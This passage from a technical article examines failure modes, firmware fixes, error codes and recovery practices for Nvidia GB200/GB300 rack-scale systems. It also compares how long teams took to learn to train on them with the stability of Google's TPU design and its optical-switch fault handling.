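| Rack | Manifold (which distributes coolant to the trays) and drip pan | Turn off direct current and liquid cooling | Diagnose the fault and, if necessary, return the rack |
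| Floor | Floor | Report the leak | Inspect by hand |

Meta designed the power board so that the fans, the management controller and one network connection can stay on in standby, which lets staff reach the tray remotely. Meta can configure how the system classifies signals from the leak sensors. A cautious setting may stop a training job because of a few drops or a faulty sensor, while a lax one may let a leak ruin hardware. A team that has run only air-cooled servers has no leak history to base that choice on.

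Leak telemetry also differs between versions of the same rack. On Nvidia's own version, one management interface never shows a leak-sensor voltage below 0.165 or above 1.815, even if the true value is outside that range. Nvidia recommends checking the leak detector's overall status instead of the raw voltage. That advice may not help much on Catalina, because Meta replaced Nvidia's leak-detection method with its own.

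### One bad part, 72 idle GPUs

The number of GPUs a failure affects now depends on which part failed. A broken GPU usually affects the four GPUs in its tray, and the other 68 may still be usable. A broken backplane affects all 72, and operators must "drain" the rack by sending it no new jobs and moving or finishing the existing ones. Cloud providers told SemiAnalysis that the number of GPUs affected and the time to recover were harder to deal with than the number of failures.

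After replacing a backplane, engineers check the alignment of every tray, install matching firmware throughout the rack and start the switch trays. They then calibrate the electrical signals on each link to suit the new copper. If links fail, they reseat or swap parts, and may have to start again with another backplane. Once the links work, they install the operating systems, reconnect the rack to the scale-out network and run a burn-in, a demanding test that heats all the parts together. According to SemiAnalysis, the whole process takes between nine hours and several days.

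Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, give a formula for the cost of such a failure. As before, let T be the interval between checkpoints and R the time to detect a fault and restart. Let J be the number of GPUs in the job, B the number that the fault takes out of service and W the repair time. If replacement GPUs are ready, the loss in GPU-hours is

(T/2 + R) × J + W × B

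Suppose a job on 4,096 GPUs saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs 25 minutes to detect a fault and restart. Each failure loses about 2,730 GPU-hours. If a replacement is ready, a nine-hour repair adds 72 GPU-hours for an 8-GPU server and 576 for a rack that contributes 64 GPUs, so losing the rack instead of the server raises the total by only 18%. If no replacement is ready, all 4,096 GPUs wait for the repair and the total is about 39,600 GPU-hours, twelve times the loss for a rack with a replacement ready.

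A spare rack is very valuable, but small operators may struggle to afford one. In a cluster of 576 GPUs, a spare 8-GPU server is 1.4% of the hardware, while a spare 72-GPU rack is 12.5%. Experienced providers with clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs told Nanos and colleagues that they keep 2–6% of their servers in reserve.

### From an unreliable backplane to firmware 1.3.6

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200. The backplane was still unreliable after extensive burn-in, and the tools for diagnosing it were weak. They estimated that a GB200 cost 1.6 times as much per GPU to own and run as an H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to justify the cost, and faster still to make up for downtime. They expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year.

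By November, Nvidia had traced one of the main problems to a firmware bug that made NVLink connections lose synchronisation over time. Anyone who had replaced cables or a backplane because of this bug had probably replaced the wrong part. SemiAnalysis agreed that firmware 1.3 would fix the bug but believed significant hardware problems remained. Operators of two-rack versions such as Catalina had particular trouble with the long cables between the racks.

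Nvidia's release notes for its own version of the rack give the dates of the updates, and the notes for firmware 1.3.6 describe the most recent fixes (Nvidia, 2026).

| Firmware | Date | Examples of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 June 2025 | First general release |
| 1.3 | 30 September 2025 | NVLink connections that lost synchronisation |
| 1.3.1 | 25 November 2025 | Failures of the link between processor and GPU; a deadlock in the NVLink control software |
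| 1.3.2 | 9 January 2026 | False temperature alarms that slowed chips down |
| 1.3.6 | 24 March 2026 | Driver hangs after about 67 days of continuous running |

The 67-day fault came from an overflow in the code that manages NVLink on the GPU, and no ordinary burn-in could have exposed it. It could also have affected many GPUs at once, because those that started together would have reached the limit together. The largest Llama 3 model needed about 75 days of computing, and a run of that length would have passed the limit unless the team had reset the GPUs along the way. In *Known issues*, Google Cloud gives a similar warning about B200 GPUs, which have the same Blackwell architecture, and advises customers to reset them at least every 60 days.

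Operators' reports from 2026 describe causes of faults beyond bad backplanes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most server failures on the GB300 racks used for the Beam model to power faults, and most NVLink faults to broken switches.

NVLink errors also occur on Blackwell GPUs outside rack-scale machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200 GPUs in ordinary 8-GPU servers, and five of them were NVLink errors. Five errors are too few for a reliable rate, but a copper backplane can't have caused them because these servers don't have one. Overall, the servers had one failure per 39,000 GPU-hours, compared with one interruption per 50,700 on Meta's Llama 3 cluster. The rates are fairly close, considering that Lablup also counted some cases of slow performance.

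### What do uptime guarantees cover?

Cloud providers have changed their service-level agreements (contracts that promise a certain uptime) because one fault can now affect a whole rack. According to SemiAnalysis, CoreWeave and Oracle began to guarantee 99% uptime for each rack. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* advertises "consistent 99% rack-level uptime", though this is the seller's own figure. In a 30-day month, 99% allows 7.2 hours of downtime, less than the nine hours that even a quick backplane replacement takes. A provider that measures uptime monthly therefore needs a spare rack to meet the guarantee when a backplane has to be replaced.

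Other contracts define a working rack differently. Some providers promise that all 18 compute trays will be up 95% of the time. Others count a rack as up when 16 trays are working, or rent out only 16 and keep two as spares or for other work. If each tray is up 99% of the time and trays fail independently, all 18 are up only 83% of the time (0.99^18), but at least 16 are up 99.9% of the time.

Two spare trays cover most single-tray faults, but they set aside eight of the rack's 72 GPUs and don't help when the backplane fails. A buyer comparing two 95% guarantees needs to know how many trays each one covers and whether the provider has whole racks in reserve.

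### The error codes changed too

Earlier GPUs logged NVLink problems as XID 74. Nvidia's *Xid Errors*, an older guide whose list ends at XID 143, defines the code as a problem with the connection from one GPU to another or to an NVSwitch. The code did not show which end was at fault, and a healthy GPU could log it because the GPU at the other end had failed. The switches had their own codes, called SXids.

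Blackwell GPUs report NVLink faults with seven error codes, XID 144 to 150, which are more specific than the older XID 74. XID 150 covers the software that manages the links, where the 67-day fault occurred. The new codes came with the chip rather than the rack, since Lablup's 8-GPU servers also logged XIDs 145 and 149. Nvidia's current catalogue still covers the A100 and H100, so a company with old and new machines has to watch for both sets of codes. An alarm set only for XID 74 would probably miss NVLink faults on Blackwell.

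The new codes take more work to read. Under the procedure in Nvidia's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog*, an engineer first looks up the XID and its subcode in a separate decoding table, then compares a field in the message with a bitmask, a pattern showing which bits must match and which don't matter. The engineer also checks the error status and severity. The right table entry depends on the driver version because the driver has used two encodings for these fields.

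Finally, the engineer checks a list of rules for combinations of XIDs and follows the first one that fits. Some rules point to an accompanying XID 154, which contains the recommended recovery action.

An XID number alone may not be enough to identify a fault. Crusoe's *How To Resolve NVLink Communication Errors*, a cloud provider's support guide, gives an example in which XID 149 means a link has gone down. On Google Cloud's B200 machines, an XID 149 that includes the value 0x02a indicates a firmware bug that a GPU reset clears. A technician who read only "149" might replace a working switch tray.

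Nvidia said in its older guide that the meaning of each message was "consistent across driver versions". Because two encodings are in use, a script that decodes XIDs 144 to 150 correctly can decode them incorrectly after a driver update, even on the same hardware. Nvidia's standard bug report is also less helpful on Blackwell because it leaves out low-level NVLink data, according to Google Cloud.

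### Rare faults and misleading symptoms

Some minor-looking faults on the GB200 known-issues list become a problem when a job uses thousands of GPUs. About one GPU reset in 17,000 fails to finish and leaves the GPU's NVLink connections incomplete, so the GPU can't run a job until it is reset again. The chance of at least one such failure is about 0.4% when a team resets the 72 GPUs in a single rack, but about 62% when it resets all 16,384 GPUs before restarting a job the size of Llama 3's. Restart software for a cluster of that size has to check every GPU and repeat failed resets automatically.

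Another entry describes a symptom that engineers know from the A100. If some switch trays reboot while a job is using NVLink SHARP, a feature that lets the switches add up data themselves, later GPU resets may fail with a GSP timeout. On Delta's A100s, staff handled GSP errors by rebooting the affected server. On a GB200, Nvidia warns that recovery may require turning the whole rack off and on again. An engineer with A100 experience would recognise the error but might well try a server reboot first, which may not be enough.

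A third fault produces no error code, so an engineer could easily mistake it for a network fault. When GPUs in two or more racks all exchange data with one another in an NCCL test, a timing bug may hang the system. This problem was on the list in January 2026 and still there in October, with no workaround.

### A slowdown that raised no error

Faults that only reduce speed can be even harder to notice. In an account of four underperforming clusters, Nvidia describes a customer who was training DeepSeek-V3 on a GB200 system inside a virtual machine, a software layer that cloud providers use to divide and isolate hardware. Each training step took 12–14% longer than on Nvidia's reference system, which ran without a virtual machine. The customer's 72 GPUs were doing about as much work as 64 would have done in the reference system.

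The slowdown depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks and launches many small kernels at every step. Dense models, which use all their parameters for each piece of text, ran within 3% of the reference speed. Nvidia requires 95% of that speed to certify a cluster, so testing only a dense model would have missed the problem.

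Nvidia's engineers first recorded a timeline of the job, which showed that the CPUs were spending too much time on the parts with many small kernels. A single-thread speed test gave almost the same result on both systems, so the CPUs were not slow. The engineers then sampled the CPUs for 30 seconds and found that 24% of the cycles went into one function, which sends commands to the system memory management unit (SMMU).

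The SMMU translates the memory addresses that devices use. When a program changes how memory is assigned, the SMMU has to discard old translations. Inside the virtual machine, each request to discard them interrupted the guest system, passed to the host and joined a single queue, where processor cores waited for one another. DeepSeek-V3 caused far more of these requests than a dense model.

The hardware already had a feature to solve this, VCMDQ, which gives the virtual machine its own command queue, but the customer's host software had not enabled it. Once it was on, the function no longer dominated the profile and the job ran at close to the reference speed.

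Someone used to H100 servers might not have suspected the SMMU, because it belongs to the Arm design on which Grace is based, and H100 servers usually have x86 processors. But the method was familiar. Nvidia also describes an H100 cluster that ran 12% slow, where engineers used similar measurements to find poor power settings and badly placed processes.

The right setting can be specific to one machine. On a GB300 cluster with new network cards, Nvidia's engineers raised the number of NCCL queues per connection from one to four, which cut training step time on 512 GPUs from 1.09 to 0.83 seconds. They advise testing this value before using it on other clusters, because on a different network it may use more processor time without speeding up training.

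## How long does it take to learn to train on a new generation?

OpenAI released its first frontier models trained on the GB200 between 10 and 12 months after a cloud provider first put the system on general sale, which is about as long as Nvidia now takes to bring out the next generation. The estimate depends on what is measured. Nvidia's programmers were still finding large gains on the H100 two years after its first shipments, while Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, cut the time it lost to interruptions by more than half within a single 22-day run.

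### Software gains on the H100

The effect of better software is easiest to see when the hardware and the model stay the same. Patel and Nishball compared versions of Nvidia's training software by training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 128 H100s. In the 16-bit format BF16, MFU rose from 34% with the January 2024 version to 54% with the December version, and the same GPUs processed 57% more text per second. In the 8-bit format FP8, throughput rose by 34%, which cut the estimated cost of training from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

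Much of the gain came from faster kernels in Nvidia's math libraries. Nvidia's engineers also rewrote parts of NCCL to move data using fewer streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units of a GPU that do the calculating, which left more SMs free to work on the model.

The best settings were not always the obvious ones. For GPT-3, four-way tensor parallelism was faster than eight-way, even though an H100 server has eight GPUs on its fastest links. The model's matrices are 12,288 numbers wide. An eight-way split cuts them into slices 1,536 wide, which are so narrow that each GPU does too little arithmetic for the data it has to fetch.

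The H100 first shipped in late 2022, so these gains came in its second year on the market. They may have levelled off afterwards. Patel and Nishball found that throughput for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. But a model that small needs no tensor or pipeline parallelism, and better communication software can't speed up its training much. Throughput for a larger model might have kept improving.

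Early users trained less efficiently because the software was immature. Meta's MFU on the largest Llama 3 model was 41%, while Patel and Nishball report about 54% for the same model on up to 2,304 H100s with later software. Meta used seven times as many GPUs, which probably explains part of the gap. If the later figure had held at Meta's scale, training would have taken about 57 days instead of 75.

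A team that bought H100s in 2025 got all of this by installing an update. For this kind of knowledge, how long Nvidia takes to learn matters more than how long any one customer takes.

### From the first GB200 racks to a frontier model

CoreWeave showed a working GB200 NVL72 system at one of its data centres in November 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *CoreWeave brings Nvidia GB200 NVL72 instances to its cloud platform*. On 4 February 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that it was the first cloud provider to make the system generally available. The table measures time from that date.

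| Date | Event | Months since general availability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Patel and Nishball report that nobody has completed a large training run on the GB200 | 6.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, trained partly on the GB200 | 10 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, trained on the GB200 | 12 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, trained on the GB200 and GB300 | 14.5 |

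The evidence that GPT-5.2 was trained on the GB200 is a little indirect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists the H100, H200 and GB200 as parts of the company's training infrastructure but doesn't tie the model to any of them. Nvidia later wrote that GPT-5.2 was trained and deployed on infrastructure that included both Hopper (the H100's architecture) and the GB200. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) more directly describes that model as "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" GB200 systems. This description doesn't specify whether OpenAI trained the model from scratch or started from an existing one, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not be the first complete frontier training run on GB200 systems.

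Release dates also overstate the lag, because developers test a model for weeks or months after its main training ends. Together with the August report, the release dates suggest that the first large run on the GB200 finished between 7 and 12 months after the chip became generally available. Patel and Nishball thought the GB200 took only slightly longer to mature than earlier generations.

Smaller jobs moved across much sooner. An executive at the AI developer Cohere, one of the first customers, told Nvidia that Cohere's programs had been easy to move to the GB200, and mentioned training jobs on thousands of GPUs. IBM trained its Granite 4.0 models entirely on GB200 racks. CoreWeave's *Inside IBM Granite 4.0* calls this one of the first deployments of its kind and mentions new problems with power density, cooling and monitoring.

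Training Granite models is a modest test of a new machine, however. IBM also used a GB200 cluster for the next version, whose largest model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Granite 4.1 30B Base*. Training it took roughly 7% of the computation used for the largest Llama 3 model. A team can get its code running on a new machine, and even finish a useful model, long before it can keep tens of thousands of GPUs working together for months.

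OpenAI also had help that most customers don't get. Nvidia says the two companies jointly brought up the first GB200 cluster with 100,000 GPUs, which then completed several large training runs. It also says OpenAI gets early access to new designs in return for feedback. A lag of 10 to 12 months is therefore close to the best case.

Dell shipped its first GB300 rack in mid-2025, seven months after its first GB200 rack and before anyone had completed a large training run on the GB200. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) names both systems, which puts the lag from first shipments at nine or ten months for the GB300, compared with about 13 for the GB200. The shorter lag makes sense because the two racks are nearly the same, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the training ran on the GB300.

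### Upstage's first months on the B200

The South Korean company Upstage used B200s in ordinary eight-GPU servers, so its experience shows how much work the new chip and its software required without the complications of a rack-scale system. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage trained a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 60 servers (480 GPUs), aiming to finish in three months.

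Upstage's software processed 3,200 tokens per second, apparently per GPU, on the older H200. On the B200 it at first processed 4,000, only 25% more, although the chip's peak arithmetic rate is more than twice as high. At that speed, training on the planned 19.7 trillion tokens would have taken 119 days. The engineers eventually reached 7,200 tokens per second, which cut the time to 66 days.

Some basic software did not yet work. Triton, a tool for writing kernels, did not support CUDA 13.0, the version of Nvidia's programming platform that the new machine needed, so Upstage's engineers patched it by hand. They also changed a standard attention routine that stopped PyTorch, the framework they used, from compiling the model into faster code. Gradients (the calculated changes to the model's parameters) became unstable when one batched matrix multiplication handled too many tokens, so the engineers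 limited the number of tokens it could handle.

These problems account for less of the improvement than one might expect. The last column of the table is a judgement based on Upstage's explanations.

| Change | Reported gain | Specific to the B200? |
|---|---|---|
| Skip padding needed only for expert parallelism, which Upstage did not use | 14.5% | No |
| Divide the servers into groups to reduce long-distance traffic | 26.5% | No |
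| Return to a 16-bit format after a sensitive calculation | 13.7% | No |
| Optimise how attention repeats stored values | 3.3% | Probably not |
| Update PyTorch, which allowed compilation and FP8 | 11.3% | Mostly |
| Limit the tokens in each batched multiplication | 5.8% | Probably |

Multiplied together, these gains would double the throughput, but throughput rose by 80%, so the individual figures are approximate. According to Upstage's running totals, the last two changes added about 1,000 of the extra 3,200 tokens per second. The rest came from fixing inefficiencies that would also have slowed a similar job on older hardware.

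The largest gain came from changing how the model was split across servers. Upstage had spread the model's parameters and optimiser state across all its GPUs, which have to exchange them constantly. Throughput was 5,500 tokens per second on 16 servers but fell to 4,267 on all 60. The engineers then divided the servers into six groups of ten and gave each group a complete copy of the model, so that most of the traffic stayed inside a group. That brought throughput back to 5,400.

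Data loading also became a problem at scale, and starting a job took more than eight hours because every process tried to read the whole dataset at once. The engineers had each process read only its own files, which cut the start time to about eight minutes. *From Detection to Recovery*, which covers the same cluster, describes a storage bottleneck that appeared at 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. Staff from five organisations had to pool their monitoring data to diagnose it.

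By January 2026, new versions of PyTorch had fixed the compilation failure, the unstable gradients and the unnecessary padding. A team starting then would not have needed Upstage's workarounds, which had been essential for a few months.

### 103 recoveries in 22 days

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how much a team can improve during one run. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, and it uses 23 billion of them for each token. Its main training stage ran on 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, including 1.7 days that the cluster spent on other work. In the remaining 20.2 days, the job stopped and recovered 103 times, or once every 4.7 hours.

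Reflection's engineers graded the 18 compute trays in each rack and gave the job the best 16, which held 64 of the rack's 72 GPUs. The other two trays ran less important work and served as warm spares, so a rack could stay in the job when a tray failed. Using the same number of GPUs in every rack also made scheduling simpler. This arrangement held back 768 GPUs across the 96 racks the job needed.

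The team had expected frequent interruptions. Its engineers had learned from earlier runs that the number of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on their own software, so they worked to reduce the time lost to each one. For example, they kept compiled GPU code on local disks for reuse, and had only some of the processes read the checkpoint and pass it on to the others. The median time from a failure to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the fault, clearing away the old job and scheduling a new one took 5.5 minutes, and starting the training program took 4.2.

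Goodput was still only 73.2% over roughly the first four-fifths of the training steps. The engineers then stopped the job as planned and relaunched it with the fixes they had accumulated to the alert thresholds, the checkpoint interval and the detection of faulty hardware. Goodput over the last 3.4 days was 92.3%.

A rough calculation suggests why these changes helped. Goodput over the whole run was 77%, so about five days produced no lasting progress. Other uses of the cluster took 1.7 days, and 103 restarts of 9.7 minutes each would have taken 0.7 days. That leaves 2.6 days, or 37 minutes per recovery, for repeating lost steps and for outages much longer than the median. The restart procedure, which the team had optimised beforehand, was no longer the main source of lost time, and old checkpoints and slow detection probably were.

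The rise from 73.2% to 92.3% likely overstates what the team learned. If the 1.7 days of other work all fell before the relaunch and are included in the first figure, goodput for that period would have been about 81% without them. The second period was also short. At the run's average rate, it would have had about 17 recoveries, so a few days with few recoveries would have noticeably raised its goodput.

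The improvement also did not fully carry over to the next jobs. Goodput was 81.3% in the following stage, which trained Beam on longer texts for 69 hours, and 86.1% in a 25-hour stage with even longer texts. These periods are short too, but the results suggest that a team has to retune some settings when the job changes, even on the same machines.

### The slow climb after a restart

Goodput doesn't account for the job's gradual return to full speed after a restart, which Reflection's engineers call the "MFU climb". The job took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95%. Including the restart itself, a typical interruption stopped or slowed the job for about an hour, although the GPUs did useful work for most of that time. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it was back to full speed.

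The steady MFU was 21%, but the average over all the steps was 18%. Because of the climb, the GPUs did about a seventh less work during those steps than they could have. A team that watched only goodput would have missed this loss and underestimated the value of preventing a failure compared with recovering from it quickly.

Even 21% is only about half the 41% that Meta achieved on the H100. Each of Reflection's GPUs did about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 400 trillion for each of Meta's, although its peak rate was more than twice as high. Some of the difference is due to the models rather than unfamiliar hardware. Llama 3 is a dense model, while Reflection's is a mixture-of-experts model, which has to send data between many GPUs for comparatively little arithmetic. A similar estimate for Solar Open, after all of Upstage's tuning, is about 23%.

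### Was the GB300 less reliable than the H100?

Beam's training had one recovery per 28,900 GPU-hours, while Llama 3's had one unexpected interruption per 50,700. On the face of it, Beam's GB300 cluster stopped about 1.75 times as often per GPU-hour.

The two counts measure different things, though. Meta counted unexpected interruptions and listed 47 planned ones separately, while Reflection counted recoveries, which may include deliberate restarts. Including the planned interruptions lowers Meta's figure to about 45,600 GPU-hours. Reflection may also have counted some faults twice, because a job that restarts on a bad server can fail again within minutes. Without the 19 crashes during the climb, Reflection's figure would be about 35,500 GPU-hours.

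Dividing by GPU-hours also biases the comparison against the smaller cluster. A storage outage or an expired password stops the whole job whether it has 6,000 GPUs or 16,000. If such faults are equally common at both sites, they add more to the smaller cluster's failure rate per GPU-hour. The GB300 cluster may well have been less reliable, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

### Which of Beam's problems were new?

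Faulty NVSwitches caused most of Beam's NVLink failures. This was a problem with the machine itself, and it appeared in the logs as XID 149. During a later reinforcement-learning stage on about 10,500 GPUs, a single fault took down several racks at once.

The move to Blackwell also exposed a software error that led Reflection's engineers to change the design of Beam. A model uses attention to relate each token to earlier ones, and divides this operation among many "heads". Early versions of Beam used heads 256 numbers wide, but the engineers found that FlashAttention-4, a widely used attention kernel, had a correctness problem at that width. Such an error can be worse than a crash, because the job continues with wrong numbers. The engineers switched to a width of 128, which more kernels supported and which did not make the model worse in their experiments.

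The most misleading fault was a bug in version 2.27 of NCCL, the collective communication library. It had little to do with the GB300, and an H100 cluster running the same version could have had the same problem. When a network card fails, NCCL should report an error so that the job stops and restarts. The bug kept that error from reaching the training program, so the job hung until a PyTorch timer killed it, and the engineers could see no obvious cause. They used a workaround until version 2.28 fixed the bug.

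Other problems would have been familiar to anyone who runs a large cluster. Login credentials expired mid-run and crashed the job. The shared storage became slow or unreachable several times, twice because of network changes. Collecting statistics from 6,000 GPUs took about 15 seconds each time, until the engineers cut this to about one second by combining many small messages into a few large ones.

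One performance problem falls between the two groups. A kernel that rescales the model's internal values occupied so many SMs that NCCL had too few left to move data. Replacing it with another of Nvidia's kernels shortened each step by 10%. The kernel and its effect were specific to this setup, but Nvidia's engineers had dealt with the same competition for SMs on the H100, so someone who knew about that would have had a good idea where to look.

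Most of the fixes that Reflection names for the relaunch apply to any large cluster, which needs sensible alert thresholds and a checkpoint interval suited to its own failures and storage. Much of the jump in goodput therefore came from learning how one particular installation behaved, and a team with a new H100 cluster might have seen a similar gain.

### A routine for unfamiliar machines

Reflection's engineers had already moved between several hardware generations in their experiments and had a fixed procedure for doing so. They are as suspicious of a new cluster or a new kernel as they are of a change to the model.

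They start with individual operations. For each important one, such as attention, they keep a plain reference version written in PyTorch. An automated test runs the reference and the new kernel on the same inputs, including some extreme values, in the sizes the real model uses. It compares their results and gradients. A software update that fails the comparison can't go into use.

Next they train a series of models of increasing size and check that the change has not materially affected the loss, which measures a model's prediction error. When they move between clusters, they compare the loss at every step and test whether the differences average to zero. Individual steps may differ slightly because of rounding, but a consistent difference in one direction suggests something is wrong. Sudden jumps in the loss or the gradients may mean that the new hardware is corrupting data.

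The comparison works only if both models start from the same random numbers. PyTorch can produce different numbers on different GPU generations even with the same seed (the value that starts the sequence), so the engineers generate the numbers on CPUs. Otherwise, a team could spend days looking for a hardware fault that does not exist.

Every new or repaired server must pass a test of two to two and a half hours under heavy load on its GPUs, processors and links before it can join a job. GB300 clusters also need tests of whole racks, which were added to the procedure because the scale-up domain is larger. Before a full launch, the engineers run the final software on part of the cluster and compare its speed, memory use and loss with what they expected.

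This routine can catch wrong results and weak parts, but not faults that appear only at full scale or after weeks of running. To deal with those, Reflection kept two people on call throughout the run. They recorded each failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and their response, and held a handover meeting when the shift changed every 24 hours. An engineer who met a strange error could search the log to see whether a colleague had already dealt with it.

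## Why have Google's TPUs changed less from one generation to the next?

Google has kept the same basic chip design in its training TPUs since 2017, so much of the software written for one generation also works on the next. It can do this because it designs the chips, the compiler and many of the models itself. The cooling, network and packaging have changed much more, but Google has published too little failure data to show how much its operators had to relearn.

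### One block diagram since 2017

In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, four Google architects argue that a block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood, the 2025 generation (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026).

Each of these chips has two large processors called TensorCores. Matrix units do most of a TensorCore's arithmetic. Each matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers and adders that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, which avoids many memory reads and writes. A vector unit does the other calculations, such as activation functions.

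On a TPU, Google's XLA compiler schedules in advance when to copy data from HBM into a small, fast memory on the chip and when to start each calculation. Many other processors instead have caches, in which the hardware controls what data to keep close by. Scheduling in advance makes the timing predictable, but it also makes performance depend heavily on the compiler.

XLA also lets Google change the hardware without breaking its programs. Google recompiles each model for each TPU, so it can change the instruction format freely, whereas a maker of ordinary processors has to keep old compiled programs running. An instruction on TPU v2 was 322 bits long, and Ironwood's instructions are more than 50% longer because the chip has more units to control. Developers rarely see the difference because they work in a higher-level language, once mainly TensorFlow and now JAX.

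The design has also outlasted the models it was built for. Google deployed TPU v2 the same year that researchers published the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Transformers now account for 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs. One part of the chip, the SparseCore, was originally meant to look up entries in the large tables of recommendation models. It now also runs collective operations while the TensorCores calculate.

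Jouppi and colleagues conclude that Google can reuse its optimisations of models, the compiler and other software on each new TPU. They also conclude that Google's software teams can tune models before a chip comes out, whereas outside developers have to wait for the release. OpenAI has a similar head start through its early access to Nvidia's designs.

### What changed around the cores

The table adds TPU 8t, the training chip described in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). A pod is a TPU's scale-up domain.

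| TPU | Year | Chips per pod | Network | Cooling | HBM per chip | Fastest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 256 | 2D torus | air | 16 GB | 16-bit |
| v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | 2D torus | liquid | 32 GB | 16-bit |
| v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | 3D torus | liquid | 32 GB | 16-bit |
| v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 3D torus | liquid | 96 GB | 16-bit |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | 3D torus | liquid | 192 GB | 8-bit |
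| 8t | 2026 | 9,600 | 3D torus | liquid | 216 GB | 4-bit |

The list leaves out the sixth generation, Trillium, because Google focused it on inference (running finished models). Trillium has only one TensorCore, so it would not fit the diagram.

Google's engineers had to learn liquid cooling in 2018, well before Nvidia's NVL72 racks made it necessary for many other operators. With v4, the network changed from a 2D torus to a 3D torus. In a 2D torus, each chip connects to four neighbours, and each row and column forms a ring. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) explain in *TPU v4* that a 2D torus of 4,096 chips would have needed many long, expensive optical cables and might have had too little capacity between its two halves. In a 3D torus, each chip connects to six neighbours, which provides more routes across the machine.

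Some tuning became outdated even though the diagram still applies. The matrix units are 128 numbers wide in v5p and 256 in Ironwood, so a matrix 128 wide that filled the old unit may fill only half the width of the new one. Ironwood also introduced fast 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), which doubles its peak rate for models that tolerate the lower precision. Jouppi and colleagues report 3,600-fold growth in pod performance from v2 to Ironwood, which includes this doubling. With 16-bit arithmetic on both machines, the growth is about 1,800-fold.

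The largest change for programmers came from packaging. Ironwood is the first TPU with two compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. On v4 and v5p, XLA could present the two TensorCores as one large core, called a Megacore, with a single pool of memory. According to Google Cloud's customer documentation, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, each Ironwood die instead has its own 96 GB of memory, and JAX treats the chip as two devices. Programs have to use collective operations to move data between the two.

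Google Cloud says this resembles the TPU v3 programming model and that customers can reuse existing software with minimal changes. That is plausible because each device has about as much memory as a whole v5p chip. But a full pod now has 18,432 devices, and engineers have to reconsider how to divide a model across them. Jouppi and colleagues nevertheless list the Megacore among the TPU's strengths. The diagram shows two cores in every generation, but the way those cores are presented to software has changed twice.

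The diagram also leaves out details that matter to kernel writers. The 2026 paper describes the two cores as sharing only HBM, but the 2023 paper on TPU v4 also lists 128 megabytes of on-chip memory that both cores could use. A kernel written around that memory would have needed changes on a chip without it.

### How optical switches replace a failed block

TPU v3 had fixed wiring, so Google could not use a pod until all 1,024 chips and their cables were installed and tested. A large job also needed a block of neighbouring chips that were all working. Since v4, Google has built pods from cubes of 64 chips (4 × 4 × 4). On v4, a cube fits in one rack and copper cables join its chips.

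Optical fibres connect the cubes through switches. Each of a cube's six faces has 16 links, and the links from opposite faces lead to the same switches, so a v4 pod has 48 switches. Tiny mirrors inside each switch steer light from one port to another. Google can turn the mirrors to make any cube the neighbour of any other, wherever the racks stand.

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a machine fails, a monitoring program on it alerts Borg, Google's job scheduler, which warns the training job so that it can save a checkpoint if possible. Borg then picks a set of healthy cubes, and a program called the Pod Manager configures the switches to connect them. The system tests the machines, checks the new network and loads its routing tables. The job resumes from its latest checkpoint while the faulty hardware goes for repair.

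The mirrors move in milliseconds, and *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, says that rearranging the cubes takes about ten seconds. The job still has to restart, but it resumes on a torus of the same shape and speed, so engineers don't have to change how the model is divided across the chips.

A cube is almost as large a failure domain as an NVL72 rack. On Ironwood, one bad chip or link makes a whole cube unfit for the largest jobs, although smaller jobs can use the rest of it. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, expect at least 130 of a pod's 144 cubes to be fully healthy 95% of the time, and at least 125 to be healthy 99% of the time. If cubes fail independently, as their model assumes, the first figure implies that each cube is healthy about 94% of the time. All 144 would then be healthy at once only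 about 0.01% of the time, so a fixed network that needed every cube would almost never work.

The size of the pod allows for this. Four popular jobs of 2,048 chips each take up 128 cubes and leave 16 as spares.

The optical switches can fail too, and one failure breaks a link on every cube in the pod. Google's software can route traffic around the missing links. Rerouting slowed each training step by 0.5% to 8.6% in the nine workloads Zu and colleagues measured. They report that 0.08% of machines and 0.04% of optical switches failed on an average day. For a v4 pod with 1,024 four-chip machines and 48 switches, that is about one machine every 29 hours and one switch every 52 days.

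### Ironwood's checks for silent data corruption

A faulty chip sometimes produces a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google expected this to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. Its main defence was to keep training deterministic, so that if repeating a step with the same inputs gave a different result, the hardware must have made a mistake.

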